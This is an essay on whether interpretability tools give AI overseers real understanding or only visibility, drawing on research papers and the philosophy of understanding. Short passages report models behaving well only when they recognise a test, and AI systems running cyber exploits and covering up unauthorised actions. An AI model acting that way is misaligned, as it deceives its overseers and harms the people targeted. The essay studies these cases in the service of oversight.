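# Whether interpretability findings give overseers understanding of AI models or only visibility

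## What interpretability tools produce and what overseers must do

Interpretability research studies what trained AI models compute internally and why they behave as they do. A researcher with a copy of a model can record every number it computes, change some of them and run it again on the same input. These numbers are hard to interpret, so researchers have built tools that turn them into labels, scores, diagrams and, more recently, paragraphs of English that a person can read.

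Overseers, the people who might rely on these tools, include anyone who has to judge or act on a model's behaviour, from a developer's safety staff to a person whose application a model has turned down. An overseer can receive a true report about a model's internals without knowing what the model will do next, how to repair it, or whether its decision was sound. Such a person can see into the model but doesn't understand it. The question is whether interpretability findings give overseers understanding or only this kind of visibility.

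### From input to output

Most of the research concerns language models, which take a text and score every word or word fragment that could come next. The model converts each fragment of the input into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers that each alter them, and converts the final list into scores. To write a whole answer, the model picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

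A model's weights are the strengths of its internal connections, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each input. The smallest unit that computes an activation is a neuron. In its simplest form, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. With weights of 3 and −4, inputs of 2 and 1 give an activation of 2, while inputs of 1 and 1 give a total of −1, so the activation is 0. One neuron is easy to follow, but a large model has billions of weights, and following the sums one at a time does not explain why it answered as it did.

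The transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, arranges this arithmetic in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running list of numbers. After the third layer, the list is therefore the starting list plus whatever the attention heads and neurons in the first three layers added. This additive structure lets researchers ask how much a given component contributed.

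*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers write a training program that repeatedly gives the model text, compares its scores for the next fragment with the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The procedure the finished model follows is not written by engineers and exists only as a pattern in the weights.

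The procedure a model learns can be odd. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report on the company's own model, Claude, describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one. This suggests that asking a model about its method cannot replace examining its internal computation.

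### What the user of each tool receives

A neuron description is a short phrase for the kind of text that activates a neuron, such as "legal clauses". In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the writing of these descriptions. They gave GPT-4 the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and had it write a description. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the description was scored on how closely the predictions matched the real activations. The scores were mostly low, with about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reaching 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025).

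A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own strength, from a list that can run to millions. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers take to represent one property, such as the mention of a city. The user receives the features active at each point in the text. These come without names, so a person or another model labels them by looking at what activates them.

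The user of a probe decides in advance what to look for. Someone who wants to detect deception, for example, collects examples with and without it and trains a small classifier on the model's activations to tell them apart. The classifier then gives each new input a score. Barez and colleagues caution that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and that the model may never use it.

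A circuit is a claim that a set of connected components together carry out some identifiable computation, whereas labels and scores describe individual parts. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), researchers trained small models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that few connections remained to untangle. One of the circuits they found closes quoted text in computer code with the right quotation mark. Two neurons detect the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention operation then copies the type to the end of the text. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit.

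An attribution graph is narrower because it covers only one input. It shows which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular output. When Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers could trace a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says such graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model takes. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to make sense of the result.

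Steering adds something to a model's activations or removes something from them as it runs, so that users can compare the model's behavior with and without the change. In the Dallas example, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model relied on the intermediate step, but weaker evidence about the whole mechanism, because changing the activations can disturb several features at once and produce the expected output in an unexpected way.

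Most of these products take training to read, though a written description of an activation seems not to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two modified copies of a model. One turns an activation into a passage of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the passage alone. Training favours passages that allow a close reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that during one simulated safety test the method produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had written nothing of the kind in its reply.

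The passages' fluency can also mislead, because they sometimes include details that the original text did not contain. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that standard training makes the passages more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported detail.

### Who the overseers are, and their three tasks

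Overseers differ in their access to the model. A developer's safety staff have the weights, so they can run any of these tools and check the result with another, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Outside evaluators have whatever access the developer has agreed to. A regulator or a court will usually be judging findings that somebody else produced, often the developer itself. An organisation that uses the model may have bought it as a service and have no access to its activations. A person affected by a decision may receive only a letter. Findings therefore commonly pass from people who can check them to people who cannot, and they may lose their caveats on the way.

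Their jobs differ too, but three tasks cover most of what an overseer might want a finding for.

One task for overseers is to predict what the model will do. The overseer predicts the output for a new input before running the model. The input must be new because anyone can repeat an output they have already seen. It also matters how well the overseer would have predicted without the interpretability finding, because people can often guess a model's next answer from watching its earlier ones.

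Overseers must also correct what the model does wrong. After diagnosing a fault, they have to choose a change that removes it and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. That change can be to the training data rather than the model's internals. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, written descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

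The last task is to contest a decision the model has made. A person does this by giving a reason against the decision that the decision-maker has to answer, for example that the model relied on false information, or on a true fact that should not have counted. To make either objection, the person needs to know what the decision was based on, in terms that connect with their own circumstances. They don't need to know how to repair the model, and they probably don't want to predict how it will treat other people.

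These tasks help define visibility and understanding. Visibility is access to true information about a model's internals, whether or not the person who has it can reason with it. Understanding is a grasp of why the model behaves as it does, shown by the ability to answer new questions about that behaviour. Philosophers dispute what "grasp" means, and some deny that knowing a mechanism is enough, but this test is adequate for a working definition. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) similarly treats an explanation as something that may enable us to answer questions about what information a model's activations hold and how that information influences the output. The definition used here adds that the overseer in question must be able to answer them, so a judge who reads an engineer's report does not gain understanding just because the engineer can answer them.

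Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability findings on five criteria: whether they match the model's real computation, how much of the behaviour they cover, whether they stay the same when the analysis is repeated, whether they pass causal tests, and whether people can understand them. A finding could do well on the first four without anyone having read it, so those four don't show whether overseers understand it. The fifth requires studies with human readers, which the survey describes as slow, expensive and subjective.

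### An invented case

In an invented case, a city's benefits office uses a language model to screen applications for housing support. The model processes each form and its supporting documents and recommends approval or rejection, and a caseworker signs the decision. The model recommends rejecting an applicant who has moved twice in the past year. The developer has run a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, and the log shows that a feature labeled "fraud" was active while the model processed this application. The caseworker, the developer and the applicant all read the log. What does each of them learn from it?

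The caseworker sees the word "fraud" and may well take it as a finding that the applicant has cheated. The log shows only that a certain pattern of activation occurred, and that a person or another model had labeled the pattern "fraud" after looking at texts in which it was strong. Those texts might have been news stories about swindlers or official warnings. If every form in this office ends with a declaration that false statements are fraud, the feature could be active on every application, including the ones the model approves. The log also doesn't show whether the feature affected the recommendation. The caseworker can't predict any better than before what the model will recommend for another applicant with two recent moves.

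The developer starts with the same log, but she can also read the texts behind the label, check how often the feature is active on approved applications, and rerun this application with the feature suppressed. If the recommendation then changes to approval, the feature affected the recommendation in this case. She would still have to find out what in the application activated the feature, and whether suppressing it for all applications would let real fraud through. Until she does some of this work, her main advantage over the caseworker is knowing that the label proves little.

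The applicant has the most at stake and is least able to use the log. To him, it looks like an accusation that gives no details. He may know the one fact that would settle the matter, such as that he moved the second time because his landlord sold the building, but he cannot tell whether his moves contributed to the rejection. To contest it, he would need to know which part of his application counted against him, and nobody in the case knows that yet.

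## Visibility, and whether it is enough

Visibility is access to true information. In the hypothetical benefits office, the caseworker can see that a pattern labelled "fraud" is active, but does not have visibility of fraud itself because nobody has established that any fraud occurred.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford point out that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They consider transparency inadequate for both. Others make a serious case that overseers can do their work with visibility alone. They accept that nobody understands the system but argue that this matters less than it seems to.

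### Three kinds of transparency

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and data used. A payroll clerk may know the rule for overtime without being able to read the program that applies it. A programmer who knows both the rule and the code may still not know that last month's payroll file was missing a column.

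Creel wrote about scientific software, where people can lack any one of these kinds of knowledge while having the others. Programmers who add new parts to a climate model often patch the code until it works, without a basis in climate theory for the changes, and after enough patches they may no longer know what algorithm the whole model follows. Cosmologists, by contrast, knew what two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to compute, but found errors in the code only when they compared the results. And when cosmic rays flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, reading the code won't reveal the problem because the code itself is correct.

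Creel notes that a person with a trained neural network's weights and an input image could trace every neuron's response through to the final classification, at least in a smaller network. This provides run transparency and, in a limited sense, structural transparency. It does not provide functional transparency, because someone who has followed every step still cannot say why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

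Which kind matters depends on who is asking. Creel's example is LIME, a program that approximates another system's decision with a much simpler formula. Applied to a diagnostic system, it might give a doctor a short list such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the grounds for diagnosing flu. The diagnostic system itself weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors and never produces such a list. A trace of those factors would be useless to the doctor, but the engineers who maintain the system might want one.

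The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this lack of knowledge epistemic opacity. In the 2009 definition that Creel quotes, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers on AI can use "opacity" to mean either a property of the system or the situation of the people dealing with it. Humphreys's definition concerns the people, which suits oversight because the same model can be less opaque to its developer than to a court. Humphreys also described essential opacity, in which human limits prevent anyone from ever knowing all the relevant elements. Koskinen takes up this notion in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* when discussing the AI systems that scientists now rely on.

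Whether a model is opaque depends largely on which elements count as relevant. If they are the individual calculations, the obstacle is time. Humphreys suggested in 2004 that even a very complex computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough to examine each step. This is impractical for a language model. A model with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications for each fragment of text, which would take a person about 32 years at one per second without stopping. Creel makes the stronger objection that someone who finished would still not know how the steps work together. If the relevant elements include the algorithm, the model stays opaque even to a person who knows the result of every calculation.

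### Full access and the microprocessor

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, pose this as a puzzle about the whole field. Interpretability researchers with a copy of the model can take exact readings and repeat any run perfectly, while most scientists work with imprecise instruments and experiments whose results vary. These researchers are like a physicist who could see and move every particle at will, yet they still do not understand the system.

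Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain what is missing using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing a machine that processes information. At the level of implementation, a network is a series of matrix multiplications, and researchers know essentially all there is to know about it. They know much less about the other two levels, which are the algorithm those multiplications carry out and the problem the algorithm solves. A network's weights and design fully determine what it computes, but a person can't identify the algorithm or the problem just by reading the weights.

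A study of a far smaller machine suggests that the size of AI models, with their billions of weights, does not fully explain why they are hard to understand. The study grew out of a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram. In Brown's (2014) retelling, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, the biologist would get a hundred radios, snip one transistor out of each and see what happened, perhaps a peculiar buzzing noise.

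Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did something similar to a real chip, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record everything that happened on the chip, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second.

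Jonas and Kording also knew what a correct explanation of the chip looked like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out with units such as registers, which hold numbers, and adders, which add them. The adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience, applied to the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would lead towards this explanation.

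"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which a chip's transistors were disabled one at a time to see whether each of three video games still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of a further 186 stopped one game and left the other two running. These 186 transistors perform basic operations, such as part of an addition, and have no special connection with any game, but a neuroscientist might mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

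Jonas and Kording next looked for transistors whose switching followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for brain cells tuned to a stimulus. They picked out five of the few that followed it closely, and knew from the chip's design that none of the five was directly involved in setting the brightness. They also tested which regions of the chip influence which others by checking whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. This test found some real connections, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic, on the registers.

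The most sophisticated analysis compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. One matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the chip's design, but someone who discovered them would still know very little about how the chip computes. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy from transistors through gates and adders to the whole processor.

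Most of Jonas and Kording's results were true but limited, so they had a great deal of visibility. The comparison with AI is uncomfortable because interpretability researchers use similar methods. They delete components to see what fails and describe neurons by what activates them, so they too could mistake a general-purpose component for one specific to a single behavior, as with the "Donkey Kong transistor".

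The comparison has limits, though. Jonas and Kording simulated only ten seconds of each game, and they thought disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they could have controlled which code the chip ran. Interpretability researchers have much more control over what their models process, and they used it when they asked Claude about Dallas. Better theory would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Engineers do understand the chip, but complete access and a set of respected methods were not enough to produce that understanding, even with a machine this small.

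### The argument from reliability

If access does not bring understanding, perhaps overseers can manage without it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To oversee a model, people need signals that are reliable enough to act on.
2. A signal can be reliable, and people can have good reason to rely on it, although nobody can say why it works.
3. So people can oversee a model without understanding it.

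The signal might be a probe's score. On this argument, the overseer needs only the score and a record of how often such scores have been right in past tests.

Medicine offers good evidence that people can reasonably rely on what they do not understand. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although it remains uncertain why it works. Evidence that patients got better justified these prescriptions. London concluded that doctors should judge diagnostic software the same way, by carefully testing its accuracy, and should not give up accuracy to get an explanation.

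In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads a thermometer can be justified in believing that the room is at 20 degrees without knowing why the liquid rises. Durán and Formanek apply this view to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They accept that simulations are opaque, but hold that people should trust the results when the simulation is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from expert judgement, the record of earlier simulations, checking the program, comparing its results with measurements, and testing whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions.

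Maya Krishnan, whose argument Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*, questions the demand for interpretability. Krishnan thinks the term has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. People who ask for interpretability usually want it for the sake of another goal, such as accurate results or freedom from discrimination, and they can often pursue that goal directly, for example by checking the outcomes for different groups. Krishnan sees looking inside the system as one of several ways to reach such goals.

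These philosophers mostly ask whether to trust a system's own results. Overseers can apply the same reasoning to the instrument that monitors the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this treating the instrument as an oracle, which one believes because of its record and not because of the content of any explanation. They think interpretability should offer more. A reliabilist could accept the comparison and reply that an oracle with a good enough record is worth consulting.

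However, a probe's record in testing can mislead if deception is much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99% of its flags are correct. If only one answer in a thousand is deceptive in ordinary use, then among 100,000 answers the probe will flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the honest ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. An overseer who knows only the 99% figure will wrongly treat many honest answers as deceptive. With all of these figures, the overseer can still use the probe sensibly, for instance to choose which answers a person should read, without knowing what it responds to.

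So it matters who holds the evidence. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that both the people responsible for a computational system and the public must be able to justify relying on its results, rather than assume they are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. A probe may be very reliable, but that doesn't help a regulator who has only the developer's word for it.

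### Two laboratories change course

Two leading interpretability teams have changed direction in a way that seems to favour the argument. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team would instead work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and have an objective result.

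Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, when the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. They could do this without a full account of how the model recognises a test.

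The DeepMind team also had disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged them largely by how closely a small number of features could reproduce the original activations. Nanda and colleagues later found it unclear how much a smaller reconstruction error mattered, and they learned more from trying to use the features in practical tasks. For example, they had expected a probe built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it generally did not. This supports the reliabilist, because being readable did not make the signal more dependable here.

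A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now devotes more time to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who rely on reading it may miss more. Anthropic wants to monitor activations directly to compensate, and a reliabilist would approve of that plan.

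Lindsey's other reasons fit the argument less well. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic wants to find the root causes of such incidents and explain them to the public, but even a reliable alarm would show only that something had happened.

The two statements therefore support part of the argument. Both teams have decided that complete reverse-engineering should not be their main aim and that they can do useful work without it. Neither says that overseers can do without understanding altogether. Nanda and colleagues attribute the field's practical successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding", which is still a kind of understanding. These are also decisions about research strategy, based partly on guesses about which research will succeed. Wiblin, who interviewed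 Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, while the DeepMind post allows that more ambitious goals might work with time and investment.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that interpretability will now have to compete on metrics with methods that never look inside a model, and that only the research that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. That may well happen, but a reliabilist will want to know what the lost understanding would have been for. The best answers come from cases where a signal stops being reliable, or where it works but the overseer still doesn't know what to do.

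### When conditions change

A system's record of success covers only the conditions in which it was compiled. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem partly because it can undermine generalisability, a system's ability to keep working on new patients and in new places. Suppose a system has learned to recognise a disease partly from faint marks that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Its record at that hospital could be excellent, but the record wouldn't show that the system might fail at another hospital.

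The problem is worse for language models, because they can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Unlike aspirin, which works the same way inside and outside a clinical trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in tests that it recognised, so its perfect score did not show how it would behave elsewhere. Barez and colleagues similarly say that safety measures that depend on a model's behaviour, such as deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, are not robust to a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

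Reliabilists can reasonably reply that overseers can repeat their tests for each new model and keep checking it in use, just as doctors keep watching for side effects after a drug is approved. Explanations can also fail in new conditions, as the DeepMind team found with its readable features. But having readable features is different from knowing what a result depends on. Someone who knew that the diagnosis depended on marks from the scanner could predict trouble at the second hospital before any patients were diagnosed there. Overseers couldn't do that from the record alone, so the objection is strongest when they must decide before they can test.

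Humphreys raised a different difficulty, about rare errors. A facial recognition system might identify suspects correctly almost every time and then make one egregious mistake. The mistake would hardly change the success rate, but Humphreys thought it could be grounds for no longer calling the system reliable. A reliabilist can answer that overseers should count grave errors separately from trivial ones. That is sensible, but it requires some grave errors to have happened already, and oversight is meant to prevent the worst failures from happening even once.

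### What an alarm leaves out

The argument from reliability also depends on overseers knowing how to respond to a reliable signal. Often they do. If a monitor flags an answer, the overseer can block it, pass it to a colleague or go back to an older model, and any of these can be sensible whatever the cause. But a developer who wants to keep the model in service and stop the fault from recurring needs to know more about the cause.

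Creel describes a case in which Google researchers studied how an image classifier recognized dumbbells. They started with an image of random noise and altered it repeatedly, keeping the versions that the classifier rated as more like a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells, but also parts of the arms lifting them. The researchers suspected that the classifier had never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm attached. They could see the fault, but they would have had difficulty identifying which neurons to change, because many neurons each respond to slightly different aspects of the object. Creel says researchers usually deal with such a problem by retraining the system, in this case perhaps with pictures of dumbbells on their own.

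A defender of visibility might cite this case, since it shows that a developer can sometimes correct a model without tracing its neurons or working out the mechanism. But an alarm could have marked some of the classifier's answers as wrong without revealing what the pictures suggested, that the answers depended partly on arms. Anyone who knew that would know which photographs to collect.

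## Understanding as distinct from knowing the mechanism

A developer could study the pictures, or ask a colleague who had studied them, and learn that a classifier's answers about dumbbells depend partly on arms. Either way, the developer would know it, but many philosophers doubt that taking a colleague's word is enough for understanding. Their doubts are relevant to overseers, who mostly learn about a model's internals from what other people write.

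People can know a truth in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that someone who looks outside can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why it is raining, what rain is or when it will stop. Understanding concerns how things depend on one another. Even to understand why a cup of coffee spilled, a person has to connect the spill with something else, such as a knee knocking the table.

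Duncan Pritchard's standard example is a house fire. A father and his young son come home to find their house burned down. The boy asks the fire officer why, and the officer tells him that the wiring was faulty. The officer is a reliable source, so the boy seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But Pritchard concludes that the boy does not understand why it burned down, because he has "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire" (quoted in Grimm, *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*).

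A longer answer might not help him. The officer could add that the insulation had worn away, that a current jumped between the bare wires and that the heat set fire to a beam. The boy could believe all of this and repeat it at school. He would then know the mechanism, in that he would know true statements about the parts and what they did, but he might still have no idea whether a fuse would have prevented the fire. *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) describes the same problem in mathematics. A student can accept every step of a proof on a teacher's word, and accept that these steps explain the theorem, without seeing how the theorem depends on them.

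### Three accounts of grasp

Philosophers often use the word "grasp" for what understanding requires beyond knowing the mechanism. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) uses "the simple view" for the idea that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. This definition is only as informative as the word "grasp", which Strevens admits is a metaphor.

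According to Jonathan Kvanvig, a person who understands something grasps the explanatory and conceptual connections among their beliefs about it. He imagines a reader who wants to know why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America. She happens to pick up the only accurate textbook within reach and works out how its claims fit together. Kvanvig thinks she doesn't know why the Comanches dominated, because she could easily have picked up a different book and believed that instead, but he thinks she does understand why. In his view, her beliefs have to be true, but her understanding otherwise depends on her "internal seeing or appreciating of explanatory relationships", not on how she got the information.

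An examiner who accepted this would still need a way to find out whether the reader had seen the connections. Alison Hills provides one by describing understanding as "cognitive control". Someone who grasps the relationship between a fact and the reason for it can manipulate that relationship in thought. Hills lists six abilities. Applied to the fire, they mean that a person who understands why the house burned down believes the correct explanation and can, in suitable circumstances:

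1. follow an explanation of the fire that somebody else gives;
2. explain the fire in their own words;
3. conclude from the faulty wiring that the house burned down, or probably did;
4. draw a similar conclusion from similar information, for instance about a factory with a damaged cable;
5. give the right explanation, faulty wiring, when told that the house burned down;
6. give the right explanation of a similar fire.

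The boy can answer "faulty wiring" when someone asks about his own house, but he has no answer about the factory. Most of Hills's own examples are moral. Someone might learn from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong because farm animals suffer, yet be unable to say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals kept in better conditions.

Strevens also treats grasp as an ability, but a much narrower one. For him, to grasp a property is to be able to recognise instances of it. His example is a biology student learning about "effective population". Biologists often assume, for simplicity, that animals in a group mate at random. When the animals mate mostly with their neighbours, a model built on this assumption underestimates inbreeding. Biologists can correct for this by putting a number smaller than the group's real size into the model, called the effective population. The student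 has memorised several formulas for it and when to use each. He correctly answers ordinary exam questions, and he knows the explanations he gives, since he learned them from an expert. But he doesn't know why anyone would use a number other than the real one, and he can't work out the effective population of a group that fits none of his formulas. An expert can, so on Strevens's account the expert has a much better grasp of effective population.

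Grasp therefore comes in degrees. It improves as a person recognises instances more accurately and in wider variety, but they have to do so without other people's help. In the decades after the Second World War, physics laboratories hired people to search photographs of particle collisions. Many of these "scanners" had no background in physics, and could learn to pick out the pattern a proton leaves while having little idea what a proton was. Strevens explains this by pointing out that the scanners did not know how to produce such a photograph. Their skill depended on physicists who did, much as anyone can recognise a fossil trilobite in a museum where every specimen has a label. A person may still use instruments, provided that they could work out how to use them.

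Strevens refines the account to handle one more case. Suppose mathematicians define a "thrime" as a prime number between 15 and 30. They tell a beginner only that the word refers to some mathematical property, and that the numbers with this property are 17, 19, 23 and 29. The beginner can now recognise every thrime but has hardly any grasp of what a thrime is, because infinitely many properties would pick out the same four numbers. Strevens concludes that recognition counts towards grasp only if it comes from the same knowledge and abilities that let the person think about the property. The beginner recognises thrimes from the list, which has almost nothing to do with the word they use to think about them.

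Users of interpretability tools can easily end up in the beginner's position. Suppose someone knows a feature by its number and a dozen texts in which it is active. Many properties could fit those texts, so even if they memorised every text, they would not know which property the feature stood for.

Strevens and Hills disagree about whether using a property is part of grasping it. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number can check whether 41 is prime, but can do almost nothing else with the idea. Strevens thinks the child's grasp is already firm. On Hills's approach, the child's grasp would improve once the child could draw further conclusions. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Strevens regards grasping the parts of an explanation as a first step towards understanding. He has only sketched how his account would apply to causal relations, which are what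 an overseer usually needs to grasp. The test there would also be whether a person can recognise the causal structure unaided.

### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

Others think philosophers don't need to posit a separate state called understanding. On their view, the boy lacks some knowledge or has it only superficially.

Grimm distinguishes two ways of knowing a cause. A person can merely accept the sentence "the house burned down because of faulty wiring", or they can see how the fire depended on the wiring and so realise that there would have been no fire if the wires had been sound. He compares this with arithmetic. Someone who reads 293 off a calculator knows that 207 and 86 make 293, but someone who works it out can also see that the answer could not have been anything else. Both people have knowledge, and Grimm thinks understanding is the richer sort, which enables a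 person to answer what James Woodward calls "what if things had been different?" questions.

On this account, if the boy realises that sound wiring would have meant no fire, he understands a little, and the fire officer understands much more. Pritchard would presumably object that the boy still can't say how the wiring started the fire. Grimm answers with the example of a cook whose eyes water while he chops onions. The cook understands why, although a chemist could add that chopping releases sulphur compounds. If the cook must know about the compounds to understand, it seems the chemist must also know the physics beneath the chemistry, and most everyday understanding would no longer count as understanding. This is a good reason to treat understanding as a matter of degree. It is a weaker reason to think abilities are unimportant, since Grimm himself describes the richer kind of knowledge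 by what it enables a person to do.

In *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), Paulina Sliwa defends the stricter view that knowing is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. Part of her case is that it sounds contradictory to say "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil", as one would expect if understanding required knowledge. Palmira replies in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* that the sentence may sound wrong only because speakers assume, perhaps mistakenly, that understanding and knowledge are the same. This somewhat weakens Sliwa's argument, but it requires many people who otherwise use both words competently to be wrong about how they are related.

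Sliwa's harder task is to explain how someone can know the reason for a thing and still seem not to understand it. Her later answer, which Palmira sets out, is that understanding requires enough knowledge. How much a person knows depends on how many possibilities they can recognise and rule out, and how much is enough depends on the context. Suppose a doctor and someone with no medical training both hear that a friend has died of lung cancer, a small cell carcinoma. The doctor can distinguish this from other kinds of lung cancer and knows what each does. The doctor can therefore rule out many more alternatives, and so understands the death better.

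Palmira objects that this leads to an infinite regress. To rule out the right possibilities, a person must know enough about the context to tell which ones matter. But on Sliwa's account, knowing enough about the context means ruling out further possibilities, which matter in some further context, and so on. The regress depends on the assumption that people must know about the context before they can respond to it properly. Palmira thinks they would otherwise get the right possibilities by luck, but a doctor may consider the right alternatives because of long training, without first working out which ones matter.

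Kareem Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial". He thinks understanding requires only the ordinary skill of evaluating explanations, which scientists use when they test an explanation against its rivals and gradually discard the bad ones. Emily Sullivan similarly argues that even simple knowledge takes ability. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, a driver must be able to notice if it turns green.

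The best reply on Hills's behalf is that the boy knows about the wiring because he can follow speech and pick out a trustworthy adult, and neither skill has anything to do with electricity, while the abilities on Hills's list concern the fire and its cause. Khalifa can answer that the boy's knowledge is poor by scientific standards, since the boy has never compared faulty wiring with other possible causes, such as a lightning strike or a stray cigarette. The two sides would then probably test the boy's understanding with very similar questions.

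Grimm argues against Kvanvig that a person who arrives at the right explanation by luck doesn't understand. In one of his examples, Becky watches a blacksmith hit a chestnut with his hammer, and it shatters. She concludes that the blow shattered it, and she is right. But the blacksmith normally heats the anvil until chestnuts burst by themselves, and he amuses himself by touching them with the hammer just as they burst. Today he forgot to heat the anvil. On almost any other day Becky would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong, and Grimm thinks she neither knows nor understands why this chestnut shattered.

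If an interpretability tool named the wrong cause 99 times in 100, a user who believed it the one time it was right would be in Becky's position. Kvanvig might still say that this user understood the model. But the user could not tell that time from the others, so an overseer would be unwise to act on the tool's result, whichever philosopher is correct.

### The model, the world and the diagram

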